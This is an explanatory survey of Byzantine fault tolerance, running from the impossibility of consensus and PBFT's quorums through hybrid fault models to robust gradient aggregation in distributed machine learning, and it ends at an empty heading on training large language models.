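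In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that no deterministic protocol for choosing between 0 and 1 can guarantee that the processes in an asynchronous system ever decide. Such a system has no synchronized clocks and no bound on message delay or on the relative speeds of processes. The result holds even if every message eventually arrives intact, no process sends false messages, and at most one process crashes.

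Their proof follows bivalent states of the system, from which either decision is still possible, depending on the order of events. It first shows that at least one starting state is bivalent. If the starting values always fixed the outcome, one could start with values that lead to 0 and change one process's value at a time until the outcome became 1. At some step, a single change would switch the outcome. But the process whose value changed at that step might crash before it sends anything. The others would then have to decide without it, and they would behave identically in both cases, so the outcome could not depend on its value.

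Next, Fischer and colleagues show that the system can always deliver any waiting message, perhaps after some others, and still be bivalent. If this were false for some message to process p, there would be a point where delivering it immediately fixes the decision as 0, while delivering it just after one other event fixes it as 1 (or the reverse). If the other event happens at a different process, the order of the two does not affect the resulting state, so it cannot determine the decision. If both happen at p, only p's state reflects their order, and p may then stop sending messages. The other processes would have to decide without p, and their decision would be wrong for one of the two orders.

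Repeating this step produces an endless run in which no process crashes and every message arrives, but the processes never decide. This happens because they can never risk waiting for any particular process, which might have crashed.

Database designers had already run into this problem. Their protocols for getting several machines to agree on whether to record a transaction all seemed to have a "window of vulnerability" in which one unreachable machine could stall the rest. The theorem implies that every asynchronous protocol for the task has such a window. To make agreement possible in practice, Fischer and colleagues suggested making realistic assumptions about timing, or requiring only that the processes decide with probability 1, which allows protocols that use randomness.

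### Partial synchrony brings back 3f + 1

In *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988), Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer took up the suggestion about timing. They studied two kinds of partially synchronous system. In the first, message delay has a bound that the designer doesn't know, and in the second, a known bound holds only after some unknown moment. An office network that drops or delays messages during an outage and then recovers is roughly of the second kind.

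A protocol should have both safety and liveness. Safety means correct components never make conflicting decisions, and liveness means they eventually decide. A protocol for partial synchrony has to be safe however late messages arrive, and only its liveness may depend on the network eventually delivering messages on time.

Under these conditions, signatures no longer reduce the number of components needed. Suppose a protocol tolerates one Byzantine fault among three servers, P, Q and R.

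If all three start with 0 and R has crashed, P and Q have to decide without R, since it may never answer. They choose 0, the only starting value. Likewise, if all three start with 1 and P has crashed, Q and R choose 1.

Now suppose P and R are correct and start with 0 and 1 respectively, but messages between them are very slow. Q, which is Byzantine, sends P the messages it would send if everyone had started with 0 and R had crashed, and sends R the messages it would send if everyone had started with 1 and P had crashed. P cannot distinguish this from a crash of R and chooses 0, while R cannot distinguish it from a crash of P and chooses 1.

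Unforgeable signatures do not stop Q, because it signs only its own messages. Its contradictory messages would prove that it is faulty if anyone saw them together, but P and R decide before they can compare them. The argument fails if trusted hardware, such as a tamper-proof counter, prevents Q from sending different messages to P and R. Without such hardware, the argument extends to any n up to 3f, with P, Q and R each standing for a group of at most f servers.

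Partial synchrony also raises the number of servers needed to tolerate f crash faults, from f + 1 when delay has a known bound to 2f + 1. With at most 2f servers, they can split into two groups of at most f. If messages between the groups are slow enough, each group treats the other as crashed and decides without it.

Designers have to choose whether to assume that message delay is bounded. *Practical Synchronous Byzantine Consensus* makes this assumption and needs only 2f + 1 copies of a service. But Blum, Katz and Loss (2019) point out in *Synchronous Consensus with Optimal Asynchronous Fallback Guarantees* that protocols designed for synchronous networks are generally insecure if the bound fails, whereas those designed for asynchronous networks tolerate fewer faults even when the bound holds.

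### Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance

*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) presents PBFT, a protocol designed to be safe however long messages are delayed, because an attacker can break a delay bound on purpose. Slowing down a healthy computer is generally easier than taking it over, and earlier systems might then mark the slowed computer as faulty and exclude it. PBFT is live as long as delays don't keep growing faster than its time-outs.

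PBFT runs a service, such as a file system, on n = 3f + 1 replicas. Each replica holds a copy of the data, and all correct replicas must carry out the same requests in the same order. A replica can't wait for more than n − f = 2f + 1 replies (its own included), because the other f replicas may never answer. PBFT therefore requires a quorum of 2f + 1 replicas to agree before a decision is made.

Any two quorums have at least

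(2f + 1) + (2f + 1) − (3f + 1) = f + 1

replicas in common. At most f of these are faulty, so at least one is correct, and a correct replica won't support two conflicting decisions. With only 3f replicas, a quorum could have at most 2f members, and two quorums might share just f replicas, all of them faulty. For f = 1, this is the case of P, Q and R. The quorums {P, Q} and {Q, R} share only Q, which is Byzantine.

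One replica acts as leader, which Castro and Liskov call the primary. A client sends it a request, and three phases follow:

1. **Pre-prepare.** The leader gives the request a sequence number and sends this assignment to the other replicas.
2. **Prepare.** Each replica that accepts the assignment tells all the others. It accepts only one request for each number under the same leader. A replica has "prepared" the request once it holds the leader's message and 2f matching messages from different non-leaders (its own may be one), which together make a quorum.
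3. **Commit.** Each replica that has prepared the request announces this to all the others. When a replica has 2f + 1 matching announcements, again including its own, it carries out the request as soon as it has carried out all those with lower numbers.

The replicas then send their results to the client, which accepts a result when f + 1 replicas report it, since at least one of those replicas is correct.

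Suppose f = 1 and the leader, Replica 0, is faulty. It sends Replicas 1 and 2 a message that identifies request 7 as a payment to Alice, but sends Replica 3 a message that identifies it as a payment to Bob. Replicas 1 and 2 can prepare Alice's payment, because each has the leader's message and two matching messages. Replica 3 cannot prepare Bob's payment, because no other non-leader supports that payment.

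The commit phase matters when the leader changes. Suppose Replica 1 has prepared Alice's payment, but its message to Replica 2 is late, so Replica 2 has not prepared it. If Replica 1 paid Alice now and then lost its connection, the other three would have no evidence that anyone had prepared her payment, and a new leader could give number 7 to Bob. The commit phase makes Replica 1 wait for three announcements. One is its own and one may be a false one from Replica 0, but the third must come from another correct replica that has also prepared the payment. Two correct replicas then have the evidence, so any three of the four replicas include at least one of them.

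A replica asks for a new leader when it has waited too long for a request to be executed. It stops taking part in the three phases and sends out signed evidence of every request it has prepared since the last checkpoint. The next leader in the rotation collects these messages from 2f + 1 replicas and proposes the prepared requests again under their old sequence numbers, filling any gaps in the sequence with requests that do nothing. It must attach the collected messages so that the other replicas can repeat the calculation and reject a dishonest result.

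A faulty replica cannot force a change of leader by itself, because at least f + 1 replicas must request it. Leadership rotates, so at most f faulty leaders can serve in a row. The replicas also double their waiting time after each failed change, so they eventually wait long enough for a correct leader to finish.

Castro and Liskov built a file system this way and found it only 3% slower than a standard one without replication. This figure is for normal operation, and their software did not yet implement changes of leader, although they had proved the full protocol correct.

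Much of PBFT's speed came from avoiding signatures. On the hardware of the time, signing a message took 43 milliseconds, while computing a message authentication code took about 10 microseconds. This code is a short check value computed with a key that the sender and receiver share, so the receiver can verify it but can't use it to prove to a third party who sent the message. PBFT therefore uses signatures only when the leader changes and replicas have to show their evidence to others.

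The guarantee does not cover secrecy, because a single faulty replica can leak the data it holds. It also does not cover a bug that all the replicas share. Castro and Liskov assume that replicas fail independently, and they recommend different software, passwords and administrators for each replica to make this assumption more plausible.

Later protocols mostly reduced the number of messages. In PBFT's prepare and commit phases, the replicas send messages directly to one another, so the number of messages grows with the square of n. With 100 replicas, a round in which each sends a message to every other takes 9,900 messages. cloudstreet-dev's *PBFT*, a chapter of an online guide, describes HotStuff as PBFT reworked for linear communication. In HotStuff, replicas send their votes to the leader, which returns a proof that a quorum voted, so a round takes about 200 messages. HotStuff still needs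 3f + 1 replicas.

### Minimum numbers of components

The table gives the smallest n that tolerates f faults. Most of the entries come from Dwork and colleagues, and the 2f + 1 for signed messages follows from the four-component argument above. The last column assumes that f is at least 1 and that the protocol is deterministic and must always reach a decision.

| Faults | Starting values | Known bound on delay | Partially synchronous | No bound on delay |
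|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | Each component has its own | f + 1 | 2f + 1 | Impossible |
| Byzantine, with signatures | One sender signs and distributes them | f + 2 | 3f + 1 | Impossible |
| Byzantine, with signatures | Each component has its own | 2f + 1 | 3f + 1 | Impossible |
| Byzantine, without signatures | Either | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 | Impossible |

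## Fault models between crash and Byzantine

When message delays are bounded only eventually, a service needs f more replicas to tolerate f Byzantine faults than to tolerate f crashes. For decades, most commercial systems tolerated only crashes. In *XFT*, Liu, Viotti and colleagues (2015) argued that overhead had kept Byzantine protocols out of practical use despite more than thirty years of research.

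Assuming that components only crash is risky, because a protocol built for crashes guarantees neither safety nor liveness once a single replica does anything worse. *UpRight fault tolerance*, a thesis on replicated services, lists other faults in ordinary computer systems, including corrupted disks and memory, faulty network cards, misconfigured software and user mistakes. The consequences have ranged from passengers stranded on a runway to companies closing.

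Assuming that every fault is Byzantine wastes components. Four flight computers tolerate one Byzantine fault, and five or six still tolerate only one. Lincoln and Rushby (1993), in *A Formally Verified Algorithm for Interactive Consistency Under a Hybrid Fault Model*, point out that the fifth and sixth computers lower reliability because they are additional machines that can break. But six computers ought to survive more than one fault if most of the faults are simple.

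### Benign, symmetric and asymmetric faults

Thambidurai and Park (1988), in *Interactive consistency with multiple failure modes*, divided faults into three classes according to what the other components receive:

- With a benign fault, every correct receiver can tell that something is wrong, because the message is missing or fails a checksum.
- With a symmetric fault, every correct receiver gets the same wrong but plausible value, as from a badly calibrated sensor.
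- With an asymmetric fault, different receivers may get different values. This is the Byzantine fault of the earlier sections.

Let a, s and b be the numbers of asymmetric, symmetric and benign faults, and let m be the number of rounds in which components relay what they heard. Agreement is then possible if

n > 2a + 2s + b + m, with m at least equal to a.

Each benign fault adds one to the number of components required, because the others discard its value. A plausible wrong value adds two, because a correct value must cancel it in the vote. The term m accounts for the rounds of relaying, each of which excludes the component whose message the others are relaying. An asymmetric fault also requires a round of relaying, so it adds three in total. If all the faults are asymmetric, the condition becomes n > 3a, the usual Byzantine bound.

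With six components and one round of relaying, 2a + 2s + b can be at most 4. Lincoln and Rushby list the largest combinations:

| Asymmetric | Symmetric | Benign | Total faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The general condition would allow only four benign faults in the last row. Lincoln and Rushby proved separately that if all faults are benign, their algorithm works whenever there are more components than rounds of relaying. The all-Byzantine bound guarantees that six components can tolerate one fault of any kind.

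Lincoln and Rushby showed that part of this gain requires no new algorithm. The original oral-message algorithm, OM(1), already lets six components survive two faults if at most one is asymmetric, but its designers had treated every fault as asymmetric, the worst kind. A new algorithm helps when some faults are benign, because it can discard bad values instead of outvoting them.

### A published proof that was wrong

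Thambidurai and Park's algorithm, Z, modifies the oral-message algorithm. A lieutenant who receives a missing or obviously bad message records the value E, for "error", and passes it on to the others. Everyone leaves out the E values when taking the majority. Thambidurai and Park published a proof that Z works.

Lincoln and Rushby worked at SRI, the institute that had designed the SIFT flight computer. They tried to verify the proof with PVS, a program that checks every step of an argument, and found that the algorithm fails with five generals if the commander has a benign fault and sends nothing, and one of the four lieutenants is a traitor. The condition allows these faults, since 5 is greater than 2 + 1 + 1. The three loyal lieutenants record E and report E to one another, while the traitor sends each of them a different order. Each loyal lieutenant then holds three E values and one order,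 discards the E values, and obeys the traitor, so the three follow different orders. Adding more loyal lieutenants would not help, because they would discard one another's reports too.

The algorithm used E both for a bad message and for an honest report of a bad message. Giving the report a separate value, RE ("reported error"), and counting RE in the vote does not fix the algorithm. A traitorous commander can send E to one lieutenant, RE to another and an ordinary order to a third. The first lieutenant discards his E and has one RE and one order, so he has no majority. The other two each have two RE values and one order, so they settle on RE.

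Lincoln and Rushby wrote convincing informal proofs for their own faulty repairs, then found the cases they had missed when they used PVS. They also used PVS to check the proof of their final algorithm, OMH, which keeps track of how many times an error has been reported, so that "I report an error" differs from "I report that he reports an error". Lieutenants discard only the errors they receive directly from another lieutenant. In the example with five generals, each loyal lieutenant now has three reported errors and the traitor's one order, so all three correctly conclude that the commander is faulty.

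All components in such a system run the same agreement algorithm, so they share any mistake in it. Lincoln and Rushby call such mistakes single points of failure and argue that machine-checked proof should be routine for algorithms on which lives depend.

### UpRight: wrong messages and missing messages

Machines in data centres crash more often than they send wrong data, so *UpRight Cluster Services* (Clement, Kapritsos and colleagues, 2009) lets the designer set two limits, u and r. In an omission failure, a node leaves out messages it should have sent but sends nothing incorrect. Crashes are the most common omission failures. Every other failure is a commission failure. The limit u applies to the total number of failures of both kinds, and r applies to commission failures alone.

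An UpRight system is safe despite r commission failures and any number of omission failures. It is also live, once messages arrive on time for long enough, if there are at most u failures, of which at most r are commission failures. This takes

n = 2u + r + 1

nodes. The reasoning is the same as for PBFT's quorums, except that a node waits for n − u = u + r + 1 replies, and any two sets of that size share at least r + 1 nodes.

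A system needs 2u + r + 1 machines to tolerate u failures, of which up to r can involve wrong messages rather than crashes. Setting r = 0 gives the crash bound of 2u + 1, and setting r = u gives the Byzantine bound of 3u + 1. A system that tolerates two crashes needs five machines. With a sixth, one of the two faulty machines can send wrong messages. Full Byzantine tolerance of two faults would need seven. Only four of the six machines have to run the application, and the other two only help order requests.

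Clement and colleagues converted two widely used programs to this design. The converted version of Zookeeper, which coordinates other services in a data centre, handled 31% fewer operations per second than the original in a mix of reads and writes. The Hadoop file system's read speed fell by 4% and its write speed by 30%. Clement and colleagues expected a small r to be enough for unrelated faults such as lost disk sectors. They thought there might be no feasible way to tolerate an intruder who used a software bug to control every replica.

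### XFT: machine faults and network faults

PBFT is safe even if an attacker controls f replicas and can also delay any message between the others. Liu and colleagues considered this attacker unrealistically strong for many systems. For example, a corrupted disk doesn't usually disconnect healthy machines on another continent. Their model, XFT (cross fault tolerance), allows for Byzantine machines and an unreliable network, but limits how much the two can overlap.

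They call a replica partitioned if it is outside the largest group whose members can all exchange messages within a known delay. The system is in "anarchy" when two things are true at the same moment:

- at least one replica has a fault other than a crash;
- the crashed replicas, the otherwise faulty replicas and the correct but partitioned replicas together number more than t.

Here t is less than half of n. An XFT protocol is safe as long as the system is never in anarchy. Liu and colleagues' protocol, XPaxos, runs on n = 2t + 1 replicas, the same number as a protocol that tolerates only crashes. It makes progress whenever a majority of replicas are correct and in timely contact. The table shows which protocols guarantee safety with five replicas.

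| Situation | Crash-tolerant protocol | PBFT-style protocol | XPaxos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number crashed or partitioned, none Byzantine | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| One Byzantine, one partitioned | No guarantee | Safe | Safe |
| One Byzantine, two partitioned | No guarantee | Safe | No guarantee |
| Two Byzantine, none crashed or partitioned | No guarantee | No guarantee | Safe |

XPaxos's safety guarantee is therefore neither stronger nor weaker than PBFT's. Liu and colleagues ran XPaxos across Amazon data centres around the world and found it almost as fast as a version of the standard crash-tolerant protocol Paxos tuned for long distances.

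The case for XFT assumes that machine and network faults are roughly independent. This is plausible for accidents but less so for attacks. PBFT's designers argued that slowing a healthy computer is generally easier than taking one over. In a system of three replicas, an attacker who controls one and delays the messages of another produces anarchy. Liu and colleagues recommend XFT where such an attack would be difficult or expensive, as in networks with several routes between distant sites.

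### MinBFT: a counter that cannot lie

If trusted hardware stops replicas from equivocating, 2f + 1 of them are enough even with unpredictable message delays. Veronese, Correia and colleagues achieved this with MinBFT in *Efficient Byzantine Fault Tolerance*. Each MinBFT replica contains a small trusted device, with little more than a counter and a secret key, that the rest of the machine cannot tamper with. For each message the replica sends, the device increments the counter and signs the message together with the new number.

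*Vivisecting the Dissection* (Bessani, Correia and colleagues, 2023) explains how this defeats a lying leader. Suppose the leader gets number 47 for a payment to Alice and number 55 for a conflicting payment to Bob. The other replicas process the leader's messages in numerical order and stop at any gap. A replica that never receives number 47 gets no further than 46, so it never accepts the payment to Bob. A replica that receives both messages has proof that the leader is faulty. Either way, no two correct replicas accept conflicting payments.

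A quorum can then be as small as f + 1. Two such quorums may share only one replica, which may be faulty but can't support two conflicting decisions. MinBFT also needs one fewer phase than PBFT.

In *Dissecting BFT Consensus* (2023), Gupta, Rahnama and colleagues criticized MinBFT and similar protocols on three grounds. One is that a client may wait indefinitely for a result it can trust. The client needs f + 1 matching replies, but of the f + 1 replicas that commit a request, f may be faulty and refuse to answer. Bessani and colleagues accept that the flaw is real but say it is easily fixed by having replicas forward proof of each decision to one another. They calculate that this adds 2% to the number of messages per request when f is 10 and the replicas handle requests in batches of 500.

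Researchers also disagree about speed. Gupta and colleagues found that their protocols, which use the trusted device less often and have 3f + 1 replicas, handled up to 185% more requests than the protocols with 2f + 1. Bessani and colleagues attribute the gap to how Gupta's group implemented the protocols. They argue that with 3f + 1 replicas, the leader must send about 50% more data, and that giving each replica several trusted counters removes the bottleneck.

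The most serious criticism is that the device may not be trustworthy. Many prototypes rely on Intel SGX, a protected area inside an ordinary processor. An attacker who controls the machine can save the protected area's state and later restart it from the old copy, making the counter issue the same numbers twice. Hardware that reliably prevents such a rollback takes tens of milliseconds per operation. Bessani and colleagues reply that a designer can keep the counter and key out of permanent storage. A device that restarts then loses both and counts as crashed. This preserves safety, but a power cut that restarts more than f devices stops the service.

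*Chimera* (2026), a design for recovering crashed replicas, still has to limit trusted counters to data that rarely changes because of their overhead. It also notes that if the counter and the saved state do not match after a restart, the replica cannot tell whether it crashed between updating the two or an attacker rolled back the state.

### BAR: nodes that cheat when it pays

When different owners run the machines, some may break the rules just to save money. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin, several of whom later worked on UpRight, introduced the BAR (Byzantine, altruistic, rational) model for this in 2005. Altruistic nodes follow the protocol even when they could gain by cheating, rational nodes deviate whenever they expect to gain, and Byzantine nodes may do anything for any reason.

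The designer assumes a limit on the number of Byzantine nodes, as usual, but all the others may be rational. The protocol has to make honesty each rational node's best choice as long as the other rational nodes are honest too, a condition game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

In a hypothetical backup service, members store copies of one another's files. Storing a neighbour's files uses resources the member values at 2 units, and the member values its own backup at 100. The service inspects each member with probability 5% and expels anyone who has deleted a neighbour's files. Deleting them saves 2 units but has an expected loss of 5, so a rational member keeps them. If the member values its own backup at only 30, the expected loss is 1.5, so it deletes them.

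The designer therefore needs to know what the nodes gain from the service, what they give up by being honest, and how they expect Byzantine nodes to affect them. Outside bribes can invalidate this calculation, and coalitions can too, because a Nash equilibrium only ensures that no node gains by deviating alone. If two nodes can profit by cheating together, the designer has to count them as Byzantine or find a stronger incentive.

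### Alpenglow: separate allowances for malice and absence

Solana, a public blockchain, now uses a protocol with separate limits for malicious and offline participants. Its computers, called validators, vote on which transactions to record, and each vote is weighted by the validator's stake, the amount of Solana's currency that it or its backers have committed. Kniep, Sliwinski and Wattenhofer announced the protocol in *Alpenglow* (May 2025). According to the Solana Foundation's *Alpenglow* (2026), it has run on the main network since 21 October 2026. The voting part is in use, but Rotor, a new method of distributing data, has no release date yet. Transactions should become final in about 150 milliseconds, down from 12.8 seconds.

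Alpenglow tolerates malicious validators with up to 20% of the stake and offline validators with up to another 20%. A block becomes final after one round if validators with 80% of the stake vote for it, or after two rounds with 60% in each. If 20% is malicious and refuses to vote while another 20% is offline, the remaining 60% can still finalize a block in two rounds.

The Solana Foundation explains that two competing blocks can't both get votes from 60% of the stake, because that would take 120%. Malicious validators can vote for both blocks, so this holds only if they have less than 20% of the stake, the minimum overlap between any two groups with 60%.

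*Odontoceti* (2025), which describes a related protocol, gives Alpenglow's size as n = 5f + 1, which is UpRight's formula with r = f and u = 2f. A standard protocol with 3f + 1 validators would tolerate almost a third of the stake being malicious, so Alpenglow gives up some protection against malice in return for a one-round path and more protection against outages. *Odontoceti* quotes an economic reason for this choice, which is that running a thousand malicious validators would probably require billions of dollars in stake. Like the BAR model, this relies on an assumption about what attackers can afford and would gain.

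### When a fault falls outside its class

Lincoln and Rushby count any fault that fits no other class as asymmetric. A crash halfway through sending a value is an example, because some receivers have the value and others have nothing. The cracked diode on the space shuttle had a similar effect. The proof remains valid for such faults, but tolerating one takes more components than tolerating a benign fault. Six components can tolerate one asymmetric and two benign faults. If one of the two supposedly benign faults is actually a crash in mid-message, there are two asymmetric faults, and the system would need at least seven components.

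Other designs fail in different ways when faults exceed the limits they tolerate. An UpRight system with more than r commission failures may keep responding, but with wrong answers. Correct XPaxos replicas may hold conflicting records in anarchy, so the protocol includes a mechanism meant to expose dangerous replicas before their faults coincide with a network fault. A MinBFT system of three replicas can lose safety if an attacker rolls back one trusted counter, because the faulty replica can then send conflicting messages to the other two.

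Solana validators have occasionally equivocated, signing two different blocks for the same turn. The Solana Foundation reports that this has so far happened only by accident, when an operator's main machine and the spare bought to protect against a crash were both running. Such a validator still counts towards the 20% allowance for malicious stake.

A software defect could affect far more than 20%, because validators had to run programs built on a single codebase, Agave, to take part in the switch to Alpenglow. The cost of buying stake may deter an attacker, but it doesn't limit how many validators a bug in Agave can affect.

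## Combining gradients when some training machines are faulty

Correct replicas of a file system should all produce the same result, so a mismatch reveals a fault. But machines that train a neural network together produce different results even when they all work correctly, because each uses different data.

Usually, a central server holds the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In each round, it sends them to n workers. Each worker runs the model on a small random sample of its data and computes a gradient, a list of how much the model's error would grow if each parameter increased slightly. The server averages the gradients and moves the parameters a small step in the direction opposite to that average.

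Federated learning trains a shared model while the data stay with their owners. Phones might train a keyboard's word prediction this way, or hospitals a diagnostic model. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, point out that such devices are often less predictable than other workers and may be open to coordinated attack. Researchers call a worker Byzantine whether it sends bad gradients because of an attack or because of broken hardware, a software bug or mislabelled data.

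### Why averaging fails

Suppose a model has one parameter, and five workers send the gradients 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and −100. The mean is −19.2, so the server would take a step about nineteen times too long in the wrong direction. The median is 1.0. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values and averages the other three, gives about 0.97.

A bad worker that knows what the others will send can set the average to any value. If the other four workers' values add up to 4, the fifth can make the average −1 by sending −9, because (4 − 9)/5 = −1. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that one worker can do this to any weighted average with fixed, non-zero weights, however many parameters the model has.

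They also explain why the replication used for file systems doesn't suit training. If every machine computed the same update from the same data, n machines would do the work of one. The machines could instead agree on an update that one of them proposed, but they couldn't check it without repeating the computation.

Blanchard and colleagues therefore aimed for a result that points in approximately the right direction. The server's result must, on average, point less than 90 degrees away from the true gradient, by a set margin, and must not vary too much. Each of the many small steps in training then tends to reduce the model's error.

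They assume that the server is reliable, though they note that it could be replicated. Because the server is trusted, like the flight computers' voter, the 3f + 1 bound for agreement does not apply, but a majority of the training machines must still be non-faulty.

### Four robust rules

Blanchard and colleagues' rule, Krum, selects one worker's gradient and ignores the rest:

1. For each gradient, the server calculates the squared distance to every other gradient.
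2. It adds up the n − f − 2 smallest of these squared distances to get that gradient's score.
3. It uses the gradient with the lowest score.

With the five values above and f = 1, each score is the sum of two squared distances. The two workers that sent 1.0 each score 0.01, those that sent 1.1 and 0.9 each score 0.02, and the one that sent −100 scores more than 20,000, so the server uses 1.0.

Krum leaves out the largest distances because two faulty workers could otherwise exploit them. Suppose five honest workers send 1.0, one faulty worker sends −100, and another sends −15.8, the mean of all seven values. The squared distances from −15.8 to the other values add up to about 8,500, compared with about 10,500 for 1.0. A server that minimized the full sum would choose −15.8. Under Krum with f = 2, only the three nearest values count, so 1.0 has a score of 0 and is chosen.

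Krum's proof requires that n > 2f + 2 and that the honest gradients vary little compared with the length of the true gradient. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) describes a modified version that needs only n > 2f.

Yin and colleagues analysed two rules that treat each parameter separately. With the coordinate-wise median, the server takes the median of the workers' n values for each parameter. With the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, it removes a fixed fraction of the values at each end and averages the rest. The fraction should be at least as large as the share of faulty workers.

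If each gradient is treated as a point in space, the geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. Because the distances are not squared, a gradient a million units away pulls the result no harder than a gradient one unit away. No simple formula gives the geometric median, so the server has to approximate it step by step.

Yin and colleagues also calculated how accurate any rule can be when all the workers' data come from the same source. If each worker has k data points, then for a well-behaved class of problems no method can guarantee an error smaller than roughly

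(f/n)/√k + 1/√(nk).

The trimmed mean achieves this, apart from constants and slowly growing factors. The second term is ordinary sampling error, which would remain even if every worker were honest. With 100 workers, 10 of them faulty, and 10,000 data points each, both terms equal 0.001. Adding workers reduces the second term, but not the first if a tenth of the new workers are also faulty.

### Small errors that add up

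Honest gradients vary from one random sample to the next, and a robust rule has to allow for that. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that attackers can hide within this variation. The corrupted workers all send gradients shifted slightly in the same direction but still within the normal range, so no single round looks suspicious. Over many rounds, the honest workers' random errors largely cancel out while the shift accumulates.

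In an experiment by Baruch and colleagues with a small image classifier, a fifth of the workers were corrupt. Accuracy fell by 66% under Krum, 45% under a trimmed mean and 28% under plain averaging. Krum did worst because it could select a corrupted gradient and use it unchanged, whereas averaging diluted it. Baruch and colleagues also planted backdoors, which made the model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever an image contained a certain pattern. On a simple task, the backdoors hardly changed accuracy on ordinary images.

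Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that any rule that looks only at the current round's gradients can be left with an error that no amount of further training removes. Their remedy is worker momentum, in which each worker sends a running average of its gradients:

new average = β × old average + (1 − β) × new gradient.

With β = 0.9, this averages over roughly the last ten rounds. Random variation between honest workers shrinks to less than a third, but a steady bias stays the same size and becomes easier to detect. The proof assumes that the same workers are faulty throughout. If an attacker could corrupt different workers in each round, the workers' histories would no longer help. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance so that attackers can't keep returning under new identities.

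One method combines momentum with a rule called centred clipping. The server measures the difference between each worker's vector and the previous round's result, shortens any difference that exceeds a set limit to that limit, and adds the average of the differences to that result. No worker can then move the result by more than the limit divided by the number of workers.

Krum and the two kinds of median can fail even when nobody attacks. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a model on handwritten digits, with half the images in one class, a quarter in the next, and so on, and each worker using one image at a time. The median-based rules reached only 75% accuracy because the server in effect learned the two most common classes and discarded gradients from the rest as outliers.

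### When honest workers have different data

Larger samples make workers' gradients more alike if all the workers draw on the same data, but they don't remove differences that arise because the workers have different data. For example, when ten hospitals train a diagnostic model together, a children's hospital may send an unusual gradient in every round. The server should keep this gradient if it reflects real patients and reject it if the hospital's software is broken, but the server may be unable to distinguish the two cases.

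Suppose four workers send 0, one sends 1, and at most one is faulty. If the worker that sent 1 is faulty, the honest mean is 0. If that worker is honest and one of the others is faulty, the honest mean is 0.25. The server receives the same five numbers in both cases, so any estimate it makes will be off by at least 0.125 in one of them.

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, measure a rule's quality by a number κ (kappa). A rule is (f, κ)-robust if, for every set of n − f workers that might be the honest ones,

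(distance from the rule's result to the set's mean)² ≤ κ × (average squared distance of the set's members from that mean).

They prove that κ can never be smaller than f/(n − 2f), and we can see why from the five numbers. If the honest workers are the four that sent 0, they don't differ, so the rule must return 0. But the honest workers could instead be the one that sent 1 and three that sent 0. Their mean is then 0.25, so the rule's output of 0 has a squared error of 0.0625, while their average squared distance from the mean is 0.1875. κ must be at least the ratio of these, 1/3, which is f/(n − 2f) for n = 5 and f = 1.

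This imprecision limits the whole training process. Let G² be the most that honest gradients differ from their mean, again as an average squared distance. After T steps with an (f, κ)-robust rule, Allouah and colleagues guarantee that the squared length of the remaining honest gradient is at most

4κG² + C/T,

where C depends on the problem and the starting point. At a perfect solution the gradient would be zero. More training shrinks the second term but leaves the first. No algorithm can avoid such an error floor in general, because there are always problems on which the error is at least of order (f/n)G². If honest workers have identical data and compute their gradients on all of it, G is zero and the floor disappears.

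Ignoring constants, Krum and both medians have a κ of at least 1 even when very few workers are faulty. This is well above the smallest possible κ, which is about 0.01 when one worker in 100 is faulty.

Allouah and colleagues close most of this gap with nearest-neighbour mixing. Before applying a rule, the server replaces each gradient with the average of the n − f gradients closest to it, including itself. Suppose three honest workers send +1, two honest workers send −1, and the server guards against one fault. The mean is 0.2, but the median is 1. Mixing changes the three positive values to 0.5 and the two negative ones to 0, so the median becomes 0.5. In general, mixing reduces κ to at most 8f(κ + 1)/(n − f), which has the best possible order of magnitude for all the usual rules.

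One experiment tested mixing on handwritten digits with 17 workers, four of them faulty, and very uneven data. Under the most damaging of five attacks, mixing raised Krum's accuracy from 10%, no better than guessing, to 70%, and the trimmed mean's from 27% to 79%. Plain averaging reached 98% when no workers were faulty.

Attackers can disrupt training without sending a false gradient. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020), five of 25 workers copied an honest worker, which gave that worker's data too much influence. The server could not filter out the copies because they were identical to an honest gradient. When the workers had different data, Krum's accuracy fell to 37%, while plain averaging still reached 93%.

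### Can better methods remove the floor?

Karimireddy and colleagues showed that this limit can be avoided if the model is large enough to fit every honest worker's data at once. All the honest gradients then shrink to zero at the same solution, so they are very similar towards the end of training and an attack stands out. If few enough workers are faulty, training can then reach the true optimum.

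Later analyses allow for both kinds of disagreement by assuming that honest gradients differ from their mean by at most G² + B² × (squared length of the mean gradient), where B describes disagreement that fades as training approaches a solution. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, showed that under this assumption an honest majority may not be enough.

Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, proved matching upper and lower bounds. Ignoring constants, the error floor without momentum is

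κ(σ² + G²)/(1 − κB²),

where σ² is the variation caused by random sampling. Momentum removes σ² from the formula but leaves G². Averaging over time cancels random noise, but a children's hospital still has different patients next week.

Their guarantee also requires κB² to be less than 1. Since κ is at least f/(n − 2f), the faulty share f/n must be below 1/(2 + B²). This limit is the usual one half for B = 0, one third for B = 1, and one sixth for B = 2.

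Another approach, used in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (2026), is for workers to train a shared part of the model together while each fits its own final layer to its own data. Honest workers' gradients for the shared part then become more alike as rounds and data increase, so the remaining error is not tied to a fixed difference between their data. This depends on the workers having a useful representation in common.

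### Training large language models

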